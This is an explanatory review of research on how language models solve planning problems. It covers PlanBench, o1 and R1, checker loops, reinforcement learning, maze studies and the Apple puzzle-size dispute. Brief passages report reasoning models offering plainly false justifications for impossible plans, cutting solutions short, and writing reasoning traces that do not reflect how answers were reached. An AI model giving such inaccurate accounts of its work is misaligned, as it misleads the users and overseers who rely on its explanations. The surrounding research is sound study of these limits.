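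Valmeekam and colleagues also tested whether o1 could recognise problems with no solution, as OpenAI had claimed when it launched the model. This ability matters in practice because a security team, for example, may want to establish that no sequence of steps would let an attacker into a network. The researchers took 100 of their standard problems and made each one impossible by adding one more "this block is on that block" fact to its goal. For instance, if the goal was to have A on B and B on C, they could add C on A. They wrote the problems in PDDL so that a model couldn't read "on" loosely, as "somewhere above".

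On plain Blocksworld, o1-preview correctly identified 27% of the unsolvable problems as impossible. In another 19% of cases, it returned an empty plan or just a dot, with no explanation. The researchers counted these answers as wrong, which is reasonable because an empty plan means that the goal already holds. In the remaining 54%, it wrote a full plan that could not work.

This result is worse than it may sound, because o1-preview could have spotted the impossible goals just by reading them carefully. In Blocksworld, a solver can get from any arrangement to any other by first putting all the blocks on the table, so a goal is impossible only if it contradicts itself. In general, showing that no plan exists is harder, because it means ruling out every possible sequence of actions.

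With random names, it identified 16% of the impossible problems but also called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. With only 100 impossible problems, that difference could easily be chance, so an answer of "impossible" was almost no evidence that a randomized problem couldn't be solved. On plain Blocksworld, it never called a solvable problem impossible, so the answer was reliable there. Chat models other than GPT-3.5 had generally scored zero on both measures because they rarely answered "impossible" at all.

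Kambhampati and colleagues later added that reasoning-trained models also produce elaborate but plainly false justifications for their impossible plans. GPT-4's wrong plans came without such justifications. The researchers worry, half jokingly, about "gas lighting" naive users.

### What the answers cost

Before o1, planning researchers had paid little attention to the cost of a language model's answers. The price depended on the length of the text, which varied little with the difficulty of the problem. OpenAI charged the same rate for o1's reasoning tokens as for its visible output, although customers could not read the reasoning tokens or control how many the model used. Valmeekam and colleagues spent $1,897.55 on their o1 experiments in less than a week.

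o1-preview cost $42 per 100 problems, 23 times as much as GPT-4, the most expensive chat model in the comparison, and about 2,000 times as much as GPT-4o mini. Fast Downward ran on a personal computer for practically nothing, solved every problem, and guaranteed that its plans were correct. It was about 150 times faster than o1-preview on plain Blocksworld and about 420 times faster on the randomized version.

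The researchers concluded that accuracy alone was no longer a sufficient measure and that comparisons of these systems should also consider cost, time and guarantees. This was fair for o1-preview, but the concern about cost soon became outdated for reasoning-trained models in general. R1, released four months later, scored nearly the same on plain Blocksworld at $2.07 per 100 problems, a twentieth of o1-preview's price. GPT-4 had cost $1.80 per 100 and solved about a third of the problems.

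The comparison with Fast Downward has held up better, but it applies only to problems already written in PDDL. For problems that aren't, Valmeekam and colleagues suggest having a chat model translate them into PDDL and a planner solve them. For problems that don't fit PDDL easily, they recommend their own method.

### A chat model in a loop with a checker

The method is called LLM-Modulo, and Kambhampati and colleagues proposed it in early 2024, before o1 existed. It generalises the experiment in which GPT-4 got VAL's error reports and up to 15 more attempts. A language model proposes plans, and separate programs, called critics, decide whether they are any good. One round goes like this:

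1. The language model reads the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. A translation step, which may also use a language model, puts the plan into a format that the critics can read.
3. Each critic checks one kind of requirement. For a Blocksworld plan, VAL can do the whole job. For a holiday, one critic might check the budget and another the order of the cities.
4. If every critic accepts the plan, the system outputs it and stops.
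5. Otherwise the system puts the critics' complaints into a new prompt, and the model tries again, until it reaches a fixed limit on the number of rounds.

A critic may report only that the plan is wrong, or it may list the errors or suggest a repair. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that critics are also easier to combine than planners, because a new requirement needs only a new critic, whereas a planner might need a new description of the whole problem. They point out that plans that pass the critics make good training data for the next model.

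In earlier tests, the loop reached 82% on a subset of the plain Blocksworld problems and 70% on Logistics. Those results are better than any chat model's on its own but worse than o1-preview's. The loop's advantage is that any plan it accepts is valid, provided the critics are correct and check everything that matters.

Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues point out in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) that completeness still depends on the language model. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) illustrates this with travel plans that had to satisfy a long list of requirements. With the full set of critics and at most ten rounds, GPT-4 Turbo produced a fully acceptable itinerary for 20.6% of requests and GPT-3.5 Turbo for 5%. Both models had the same critics, so the difference came from the quality of the itineraries they proposed.

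The method checks plans externally because language models can't be trusted to know when a plan is right. But it also relies on their guesses being far better than random. A program that strung together random Blocksworld actions and sent them to VAL would also be sound, but it would be useless. "Approximate retrieval" therefore has to be fairly capable for the loop to work at all.

*A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) is the Arizona State group's peer-reviewed follow-up to its o1 tests. It extends the evaluation to scheduling, where the activities are already given and the task is to fit them into the available time. The group argues that o1's accuracy is misleading by itself, because other ways of spending the same money on an answer can do just as well.

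*Planning in Strawberry Fields* reports results on calendar scheduling, in which the model has to find a meeting time that suits everyone. GPT-4o mini in a loop with a checker scored 97% and cost $2.48, while o1-mini alone scored 94% and cost $2.70.

The result is real, but calendar scheduling is a favourable case for the loop. A working week contains only a few dozen possible meeting times, so a model that guesses sensibly and is told which guesses fail will soon find one that works. Blocksworld has many more possible plans, and the same kind of feedback had fixed few of GPT-4's failures on Mystery Blocksworld. The calendar result shows that a cheap model with a checker can match a reasoning-trained one when good guesses are easy to make. It doesn't show that this holds for disguised planning problems, where o1-preview's advantage was greatest.

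The comparison is also uneven, since GPT-4o mini had an exact checker and o1-mini didn't. Valmeekam and colleagues also put o1 into such a loop, and its accuracy improved further. Kambhampati and colleagues take this to mean that reasoning-trained models are "better generators", which make more good guesses than chat models but still need an external check. This is sensible advice for anyone who has to rely on the plans, but it understates what the models can do. o1-preview solved 97.8% of the plain problems with no checker and only one attempt at an answer, so its own reasoning had mostly done whatever checking those problems required.

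### Tests by other groups

Two other groups tested early reasoning-trained models on a wider range of domains. *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (2024), a self-described pilot evaluation from the University of Texas, compared GPT-4, o1-mini and o1-preview on six domains. o1-preview was relatively good at following each domain's rules, which the researchers credited to its checking its own work as it went. That is plausible, but the chain of thought was hidden, so they could only infer this from the answers.

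o1-preview became less reliable as the problems grew more complex, especially where it had to keep track of positions in space. The group also replaced names with random symbols. In Grippers, where robots carry objects between rooms, o1-preview coped reasonably well. In Termes, where robots build structures out of blocks and climb on them as they go, it did badly. This fits the PlanBench results. Disguised names were no longer an absolute barrier, but they still hurt, and they hurt more when the state was hard to track.

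The other group, at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology, was interested in planning for robots. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) gave nine models 93 PDDL problems from five domains that the International Planning Competition used between 2000 and 2014. Fast Downward, with ten minutes per problem, failed on two. The best language models were the full o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its "thinking" mode, which each solved 63.4%. The entry labelled "Llama DeepSeek R1" is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1, not the R1 that the Arizona State group tested.

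Two of the models came in versions with and without extended reasoning. With it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 58.1% to 63.4%, only five more problems, and Gemini 2 Flash's rose from 23.7% to 35.5%. These gains are much smaller than the jump on Mystery Blocksworld. One reason may be that Goebel and Zips prompted every model to outline its strategy and justify each action, so even the versions without extended reasoning wrote out some of their reasoning. Another may be that the problems used ordinary names and had been public for years. Goebel and Zips noticed that models without reasoning training did very well on the elevator problems and suspected that this domain was in their training data, but they couldn't tell recall from planning because they hadn't disguised any names.

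A robot could have carried out 73.4% of the actions in o1's plans, but only 51.1% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode, although the two models solved the same number of problems. A robot following one of Claude's failed plans would probably have got stuck sooner than one following a failed plan from o1. However, o1 sometimes reasoned at length and then wrongly concluded that a problem had no solution. On PlanBench, o1-preview had made that mistake only when the names were random.

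All nine models had trouble with the same two domains, Barman and Tidybot. In Barman, a robot mixes drinks and must empty and clean each glass before refilling it. In Tidybot, robots with grippers of limited reach tidy a house where objects get in each other's way. In both domains, a solver can fail by losing track of a small detail, such as a dirty glass, many steps after it last mattered.

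## What reasoning training adds, and what longer thinking adds

o1 and R1 solved far more planning problems than chat models, but their scores alone don't explain why. The two kinds of model differ both in their training and in how much they write before answering. The best evidence on which difference matters comes from DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1, and from experiments that change one of the two while holding the other fixed.

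### How reinforcement learning on checkable answers works

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe two models. They made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which had only learned to predict text. R1, the model that the Arizona State group tested, went through several extra stages. The core procedure is the same, and for R1-Zero one training step goes like this:

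1. Take 32 questions whose answers a program can check.
2. Have the model answer each question 16 times, with some randomness so that the answers differ. Each time it writes a chain of thought and then a final answer.
3. Give a reward if the final answer is correct, and another if the reasoning and the answer are in the required format. The content of the reasoning doesn't affect the reward.
4. Compare each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same question.
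5. Adjust the model so that the better answers become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

R1-Zero went through 10,400 of these steps. The comparison in step 4 yields a number called the advantage. If the model gives G answers and the i-th earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose the question were a Blocksworld problem, with VAL as the checker, and 4 of the 16 plans worked. Leaving aside the format reward, the mean is 0.25, so each working plan gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failed one about −0.6. If only one plan had worked, its advantage would have been almost +4, so a rare success gets a much stronger push than a common one. If no plan had worked, all the rewards would have been equal and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

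The update in step 5 tries to maximise the average, over all the answers, of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the adjusted model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Making a good answer more likely raises ρᵢAᵢ, but clipping removes any gain from raising ρᵢ above 1 + ε in a single update. D measures how far the model has drifted from an earlier copy of itself. DeepSeek set its weight, β, to only 0.001, so the penalty for drifting was small.

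The advantage applies to the whole text of an answer. A chain of thought that contains a mistake and later corrects it therefore gets as much credit as one that was right from the start, and so does a muddled one that reaches the right answer by luck.

### Why this could help with planning

A preprint of the same work, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists about 26,000 training questions in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. Formal planning was not one of the categories, although the logic questions included ciphers, arithmetic games and puzzles that require combining clues. Yet R1 did far better than any chat model on PlanBench, even when the names were disguised.

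The likely reason is that long calculations and plans fail in similar ways. One wrong intermediate value usually spoils a mathematical answer, so the training favours text that keeps track of those values. Checking a step before relying on it, or abandoning an approach that leads to a contradiction, also raises the chance of a reward. Solving a Blocksworld problem requires the same tracking, checking and backtracking.

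Over its training, R1-Zero increasingly reconsidered its own work and tried alternatives, though no one had shown it examples of this during reinforcement learning. Its answers grew steadily longer, and at one point it suddenly began to use "wait" much more often when reconsidering. Its score on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

However, the habits may not have been entirely new. The DeepSeek researchers write that the base model had already been trained on a lot of worked reasoning, including web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. They think this enabled it to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then select the good ones. The advantage formula is consistent with this, since training can only strengthen a solution that the model sometimes finds.

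R1's chains of thought are weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning produces. Before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on thousands of examples that people and another model had rewritten in a conversational first-person style, with reflection and checking included. DeepSeek warns in its preprint that R1's vivid reasoning patterns mainly reflect this engineering.

### The same model with thinking on and off

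Three explanations could account for the gain in planning. Training may have changed the model so that it plans better regardless of how much it writes. The model may do better because it writes more, which gives it more computation for each answer. Or chat models may already have been able to find good plans occasionally, and training made them do so reliably. More than one of these can be true, and the evidence suggests that the longer text accounts for most of the gain, but that a model needs training to use it well.

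Some models let users switch their thinking off, so researchers can vary how much text a model writes without changing the model. *BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) does this with 1,000 everyday planning problems written in Bangla. In one, a student must print an exam card, which takes ten minutes at a shop that opens at 8:00, and then travel for 25 minutes to the exam centre. She can arrive by 8:35, which is early enough if the gate closes at 8:45 but too late if it closes at 8:30. About a quarter of the problems are impossible in this way, so always answering "infeasible" would score 25.6%.

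Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scored 30.9% with thinking off, barely better than that program, and 80.3% with thinking on. This gain of 49 points is much larger than the gain from using a bigger model. With thinking off, going from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) raised the score by about 28 points, from 3.3% to 30.9%.

Thinking's advantage over model size is even larger for making plans. A larger model was much better at recognising impossible problems, partly because it answered "infeasible" more often, including to 41% of the solvable problems. The share of solvable problems it planned correctly rose only from 4.2% to 19.5%. Thinking then raised that share to 76.9%. Correct plans therefore account for about 43 of the 49 points gained from thinking, but only 11 of the 28 gained from size.

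| Qwen3.5 model | Overall score | Correct plan, if one exists | "Infeasible", if a plan exists | "Infeasible", if none exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, thinking off | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 9B, thinking off | 19.6% | 12.8% | 21.8% | 39.5% |
| 27B, thinking off | 30.9% | 19.5% | 41.0% | 64.1% |
| 27B, thinking on | 80.3% | 76.9% | 2.0% | 90.2% |

This is strong evidence that a reasoning-trained model needs to write to plan well. It doesn't show that writing would help a model without that training as much, because Qwen3.5-27B has had reasoning training whether thinking is switched on or off. GPT-4, which had no such training, gained almost nothing on plain Blocksworld from writing out every state. The benchmark also somewhat exaggerates the difference thinking makes, because with thinking off the model had to reply with only a formatted answer. Thinking made much less difference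 in Goebel and Zips's tests, where every model explained its steps.

R1-Zero's training provides a second piece of evidence about length. DeepSeek limited each answer to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps, then doubled the limit. Guo and colleagues report that answer length and performance both jumped at that point. The training method hadn't changed, so the old limit had probably been limiting the model's performance.

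### Many tries by a chat model against one by a reasoning-trained model

If chat models can already plan but do so unreliably, they should often succeed when given several tries and a perfect checker to pick the best one. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested this on eight kinds of task in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*. They ran each model five times on each problem and recorded its average score and its "best of five", which counts a problem as solved if any of the five answers is right.

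Two of the tasks are relevant here. In calendar planning, the model has to find a meeting time that satisfies constraints such as availability, time zones and gaps between meetings. In satisfiability, it has to assign true or false to each of up to 15 variables so that every condition in a list holds. Satisfiability is a clean test of searching among alternatives, though it isn't planning, and no simple recipe like the one for Blocksworld solves it.

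| Model | Calendar, average | Calendar, best of five | Satisfiability, average | Satisfiability, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.9% | 59.2% | 13.0% | 35.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34.3% | 59.2% | 23.6% | 43.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 38.9% | 60.7% | 25.4% | 56.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.5% | 71.3% | 12.9% | 25.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 79.2% | 91.8% | 81.3% | 95.2% |
| o1 | 86.1% | 92.5% | 88.9% | 98.4% |

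Five tries doubled GPT-4o's calendar score, so it could solve many problems that it usually got wrong. But even the best chat model, with five tries and a perfect checker, scored lower than o1 or R1 averaged with one try. The gap was much larger on satisfiability.

The failures were also concentrated in the same problems. If GPT-4o had had the same 27.9% chance on every calendar problem, five independent tries would have solved about 81% of them. It actually solved 59% and failed all five tries on the other 41%. Unreliability therefore explains part of the difference between the two kinds of model, but the chat models had little or no chance of solving many of the problems.

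More tries don't necessarily close the gap. The Microsoft group gave GPT-4o up to 256 tries at the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Its score rose from 42% to 95% on 100 easy problems, close to o1's, but hardly improved on 100 hard ones. This fits the advantage formula, in which a model learns from a problem only if at least one of its answers succeeds. Training can presumably make a chat model reliable on the easy problems directly, but the model has to build up methods on easier problems before it can solve the hard ones.

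On the calendar tasks, the chat models' answers met on average roughly two thirds to three quarters of the constraints, but they often missed one or two, and a meeting time that breaks even one is useless. Balachandran and colleagues credit the reasoning-trained models' advantage to checking an answer and trying again. That would explain why five separate tries are a poor substitute. Within one chain of thought, a model can use what it learned from its last mistake, which it can't do if it starts afresh each time.

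The mazes in the same study don't test planning, because the route is already marked and the questions ask about it, for example how many right turns it has. Llama's best of five (80.7%) was slightly higher than o1's average (80.0%), but the questions are multiple choice, and with four options, five random guesses would include the right answer 76% of the time. For planning, the maze results offer only a general caution about reasoning training, since R1 averaged 47.5%, nine points below Llama's average.

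### How much computing power the gain is worth

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tried to measure the value of reasoning training in computing power. For a family of models, its researchers fitted a curve relating benchmark scores to the computing power used in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They then used the curve to estimate how much pre-training computing power a chat model would have needed to match its reasoning-trained counterpart. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much to match o1. Their central estimate across tests is around ten times, though individual estimates for Claude models ranged from 1 to 100 times.

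They also tried to separate the effect of training from the effect of thinking time. They assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, so the gain from 3.5 to 3.7 with thinking off would measure the training, and the further gain from turning thinking on would measure the extra time. On that assumption, the two contributed about equally, and because the gains multiply, each would be roughly a factor of three.

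This probably overstates the share that comes from training alone. Even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor, so part of the half credited to training comes from writing more. Epoch AI acknowledges that Anthropic may also have improved the model in other ways between the two versions. With thinking on, the model wrote 10 to 20 times as much as with thinking off.

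The tenfold figure comes from mathematics and science tests, and it would be a mistake to apply it to planning. The gain from reasoning varied a lot across the benchmarks Epoch examined, and there was essentially none on about a tenth of them. The method would not work on Mystery Blocksworld, because it relies on scores that rise with computing power, and chat models' scores there hardly rose. A curve fitted to those scores would be almost flat, and no realistic amount of pre-training would bring it up to o1-preview's score.

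### Training models directly on planning

Researchers have also trained models directly on planning problems, which can show whether reinforcement learning is essential. Verma, La and colleagues (2025) got large gains without it in *Teaching LLMs to Plan*. They first trained Llama 3 8B, a small chat model, on correct and deliberately faulty plans, each with an explanation of why its actions were or weren't possible. The model then wrote its own plans as chains of states and actions. VAL checked every step, and the researchers trained the model further on VAL's reports, for up to 15 rounds. The model received no feedback at test time.

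| Llama 3 8B | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28% | 1% | 11% |
| First phase only | 78% | 32% | 23% |
| Both phases, VAL reports only "valid" or "invalid" | 89% | 49% | 72% |
| Both phases, VAL explains each error | 94% | 64% | 79% |

Each score is based on 100 problems, so differences of a few points mean little. But the rise from 1% to 64% on Mystery Blocksworld is very large, and it puts an 8-billion-parameter model above o1-preview, though the two were tested on different problems. Fine-tuning on finished plans had helped GPT-3 much less. The main difference is that Verma's group trained the model to write out each state and check each precondition. They tested it only on PlanBench domains, so the result doesn't show that the skill carries over to unfamiliar kinds of problem, as R1's apparently did.

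Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, offer a theory of why finished plans teach so little. They treat planning as finding a path through a network, in which each node is an arrangement of blocks and each link is a legal move. Suppose a model chooses its next node by looking only at its current node and its target. They prove that the best such a model can do in ordinary supervised training is to copy frequencies:

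P(next = k | target, current) = N(target, current, k) / Σₖ′ N(target, current, k′)

N counts how often that combination appears in the training paths. If the paths to some goal went from the current arrangement to X nine times and to Y once, the model will choose X 90% of the time, even if Y is just as good. If a combination never appears, the formula allows any answer. So training on paths from A to B and from B to C gives a model no basis for finding the path from A to C.

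With a reward of 1 for a correct path and 0 for an incorrect one, basic reinforcement learning is the same as supervised training on the model's own correct answers. Its advantage is that the model keeps finding new correct paths and learning from them, and can then find others. In experiments with a very small network, reinforcement learning improved results on new problems, while further supervised training on the old paths made them worse.

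It also made the model produce fewer and fewer different paths, even after the model was solving every training problem, until it produced only one for each. At that stage its performance on new problems began to fall. A penalty for drifting from the original model, like DeepSeek's βD term, preserved more variety but limited accuracy.

The networks in these experiments wrote the path without a chain of thought, so the gain came entirely from a change in the model. This is the clearest evidence for the first of the three explanations, but a single-layer network is far simpler than R1. The theory also makes the success of Verma's group less surprising, because their method, though not reinforcement learning, also had the model learn from its own attempts after a program had checked them.

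### Does the written reasoning do the searching?

When a model tries a move in its chain of thought, finds it impossible and goes back, it appears to be searching. The search may take place in the text itself, and training on such text may work because it teaches a search procedure. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested the second idea with mazes, where every line of the reasoning could be checked.

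Researchers trained small language models from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells. Each example contained a maze, a record of a search through it, and a path to the goal. The records came from A*, a standard search algorithm that first explores the cells with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. One group of models trained on the correct records. Another trained on shuffled records, so that each maze kept its own correct path but came with a record of a search through a different maze. The researchers then trained both groups further with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method used for R1.

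One main type of maze has winding corridors with no loops, and the other has walls scattered at random. The table shows how many new mazes of the same type each model solved.

| Text before the path in training | Corridors | Corridors, after reinforcement learning | Scattered walls | Scattered walls, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – | – | – |
| Search record for this maze | 79.9% | 89.6% | 56.2% | 89.1% |
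| Search record for another maze | 83.3% | 99.5% | 89.1% | 98.5% |

The models trained on the shuffled records did at least as well as the others, and much better on mazes with scattered walls. None of the records they wrote was a valid search of the maze they were solving, so they did not find the path by following the procedure they wrote out.

Even in the models with correct records, a correct answer didn't always follow a valid written search. In mazes with scattered walls, 81% of the correct paths initially followed a valid record. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 33 points, but the share with a valid record fell to 43%. *Position* (2025) had argued that we should expect this, because such training usually rewards the final answer and ignores the text before it. The decline isn't inevitable, though, since the records in the corridor mazes stayed about 98% valid.

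An irrelevant record improved the model's answers as much as search-like text did, which refutes the common inference that the text must be the search because it improves answers. One possible reason is that writing any text gives the model more steps of internal computation before it has to commit to a path. That would fit the large effect of switching thinking on, which shows that a model needs to write text but not that the text must be true. The researchers themselves suggest that consistency matters most. Accuracy fell when they shuffled only a small share of the records, and it recovered as the share approached 100%.

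The experiment also weakens the argument that a model that writes more on harder problems, as o1-preview did, must be searching. On corridor mazes like those a model was trained on, the length of its record closely followed how much searching A* needed (a rank correlation of 0.98). On mazes with scattered walls, which the model hadn't seen before, the two were unrelated (0.02).

The maze results don't show that R1's or o1's chains of thought are irrelevant to their plans. The maze models learned to imitate a fixed format, and those trained on shuffled records could do just as well by ignoring them, since the records contained nothing useful about the maze. In R1's training, a chain of thought that helped the model reach the answer was more likely to earn a reward, so training favoured useful text, though not necessarily accurate text. The repeated-sampling results also fit better with models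 that build on what they have written than with models that benefit only from the delay. However, even a convincing written search doesn't establish how the model found a particular plan.

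## The 2025 dispute over puzzles of growing size

Most of the tests so far used problems of a fixed size. Another approach is to enlarge one puzzle step by step until a model fails. o1-preview had already done much worse on Blocksworld problems with more blocks, and in June 2025 a group at Apple published a study based on this approach. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that reasoning-trained models fail completely beyond a certain puzzle size, and suggested that current methods may be running into fundamental barriers. Newspapers covered the paper, and some readers took it as proof that the models don't reason at all. Critics soon attacked its methods.

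### Four puzzles and four findings

The group used four puzzles, each with a size n that can go up by one:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** A stack of n disks must move from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and no disk may ever sit on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker jumping.** In a row, n red checkers and n blue ones face each other across one empty space. They must swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
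- **River crossing.** A boat must take n actors and their n agents across a river. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat holds two people for up to three pairs, and three people for more.
- **Blocksworld.** The solver must merge two stacks into one, with a single spare place for a third stack. This rules out the usual recipe of putting every block on the table.

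For each size, the researchers collected 25 answers per model and had a program check every move. Models could write up to 64,000 tokens. The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and between R1 and DeepSeek-V3, a chat model with the same underlying network.

On the smallest puzzles, models without thinking matched or outperformed those with it, and used fewer tokens. Thinking gave a clear advantage on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest ones, every model's score fell close to zero, so thinking had only delayed the collapse. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks.

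The group also found that the models' chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles grew, then got shorter near the point where accuracy collapsed, although most of the token allowance was still unused. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weakest in Claude.

Fourth, the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size when the researchers put a solution algorithm in the prompt, in both the Tower of Hanoi and checker jumping. This was the most surprising finding, because carrying out a known method should take much less work than discovering one.

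This evidence is weaker than it looks for checker jumping. The Hanoi algorithm produces the right moves directly, but the checkers algorithm is a general search that tries each possible move and backs up from dead ends. A model that followed it would still have had to do all the searching.

### Impossible crossings

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment written largely by the language model Claude Opus. Its clearest point is that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. With a three-person boat, at most five pairs can cross, but Apple also tested six or more pairs and marked the models wrong for not solving them.

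Shojaee and colleagues dropped these sizes from a revised version of the paper. They replied that the models' accuracy had already mostly collapsed by three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 crossings.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable river-crossing puzzles. Gemini had little trouble with the two-person boat, which Apple had used for two and three pairs. With a boat for four, it got 100 pairs across in about 200 crossings. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three.

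The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because with four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can row back repeatedly without any actor leaving their agent. No such easy routine exists for five pairs in a three-person boat. Still, the early collapse Apple reported on this puzzle evidently depended on which models it tested, and solution length was a poor guide to difficulty.

### Answers too long to write

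The other main objection was that the models ran out of tokens. Lawsen estimates that writing one Hanoi move takes about ten tokens. Ten disks need 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 moves, or roughly 10,000 tokens. Twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen need about 82,000, which exceeds the models' token limit. A critic on X, quoted in VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not*, had made the same point about puzzles with more than 13 disks. Willison, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, also thought the study mainly showed that puzzles can grow until a model runs out of tokens.

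The critics were right about the largest puzzles, and Apple removed all those with more than 12 disks. But a puzzle with eight disks takes only 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens, and most models' accuracy had already collapsed by nine disks. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that models cut their answers short long before they have to. In one replication, a model wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

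Shojaee and colleagues have a good answer to the objection that the models were only saving space. The first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 with eight disks, and around move 100 with ten. Saving space would explain missing moves, but not mistakes early in the solution.

Two replications support the original findings. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to eight disks. Accuracy fell to almost zero even though no answer reached the token limit. Dellibarda Varela's group asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached, but it still failed consistently from about eight disks.

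Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of the solution itself. They nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are standard and probably in the training data, so a model could recite one without understanding the puzzle. That's fair, but the result does show that the models had a correct method available and failed when they had to carry it out step by step.

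Lawsen's last objection concerns Blocksworld. The prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just any solution, but the checker accepted any valid one. The revised paper's prompt omits the word "minimum". Asking for the shortest solution may help explain why R1 solved only 44% of Apple's four-block puzzles but 97% of PlanBench's plain problems, which have three to five blocks. Apple's limit of three stacks probably also contributed.

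### How small errors add up

If a model gets each move right with probability p and its errors are independent, as in the earlier estimates for GPT-4 and o1-preview, its chance of getting n moves in a row right is pⁿ. Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles n, so even a model with a very low error rate soon becomes unlikely to solve the puzzle as disks are added.

| Disks | Moves | Solved at 99% per move | Solved at 99.9% | Solved at 99.99% |
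|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% | 66% |

A model with 99.9% accuracy per move would almost always solve the puzzle with five disks but almost never with twelve. On a graph of success rate against number of disks, this looks like a sudden loss of ability, although the model is equally reliable on every move.

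By the same arithmetic, a small improvement in accuracy per step can let a model complete much longer tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to show that a model with accuracy p per step can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with a success rate of s. They tested how many steps models could complete on a very simple task, in which the model looks up numbers and keeps a running total. At a success rate of 80%, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. By the formula, Gemini made about one error in 540 steps and GPT-5 about one in 10,000. This small difference in accuracy per step let GPT-5 complete a task 18 times as long.

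A constant error rate can't fully explain Apple's results, however. Claude solved nearly all of the five-disk puzzles. If that means 95%, it got each move right about 99.8% of the time, and at that rate it should have solved around two thirds of the eight-disk puzzles. It solved almost none, so each move must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew.

A model's early errors can lead it to make more errors later, which is one way accuracy can collapse as puzzles grow. Sinha and colleagues found this effect in a chat model by planting errors in its earlier answers. Qwen3 models with thinking on didn't show the effect, so it probably doesn't explain the collapse of reasoning-trained models.

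Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose another. At each step, a model should attend to only a few relevant tokens, but it also gives some weight to irrelevant ones. They suggest that these small disturbances build up over a long text until they tip the model into a wrong token. If c is the length of the task, r a noise level, and the output can go wrong in two independent directions, their formula becomes

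accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r c²))

Suppose a model solves half of the puzzles that take 100 moves. With a constant error rate per move, it would solve 71% of those that take 50 moves and 25% of those that take 200. Under this formula, the figures are 94% and 16%. Accuracy stays high for longer and then drops faster, which looks more like a collapse.

They tested the general version of the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1. The models had to write the first c moves of a ten-disk Hanoi puzzle, with the disks relabelled at random so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. The prompt included a simple rule for which disk to move at each step. The formula fitted the results well, while a constant error rate fitted them poorly. But because the puzzle always had ten disks, the experiment doesn't explain another of Apple's observations, that Claude sometimes made its first error earlier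 with twelve disks than with ten.

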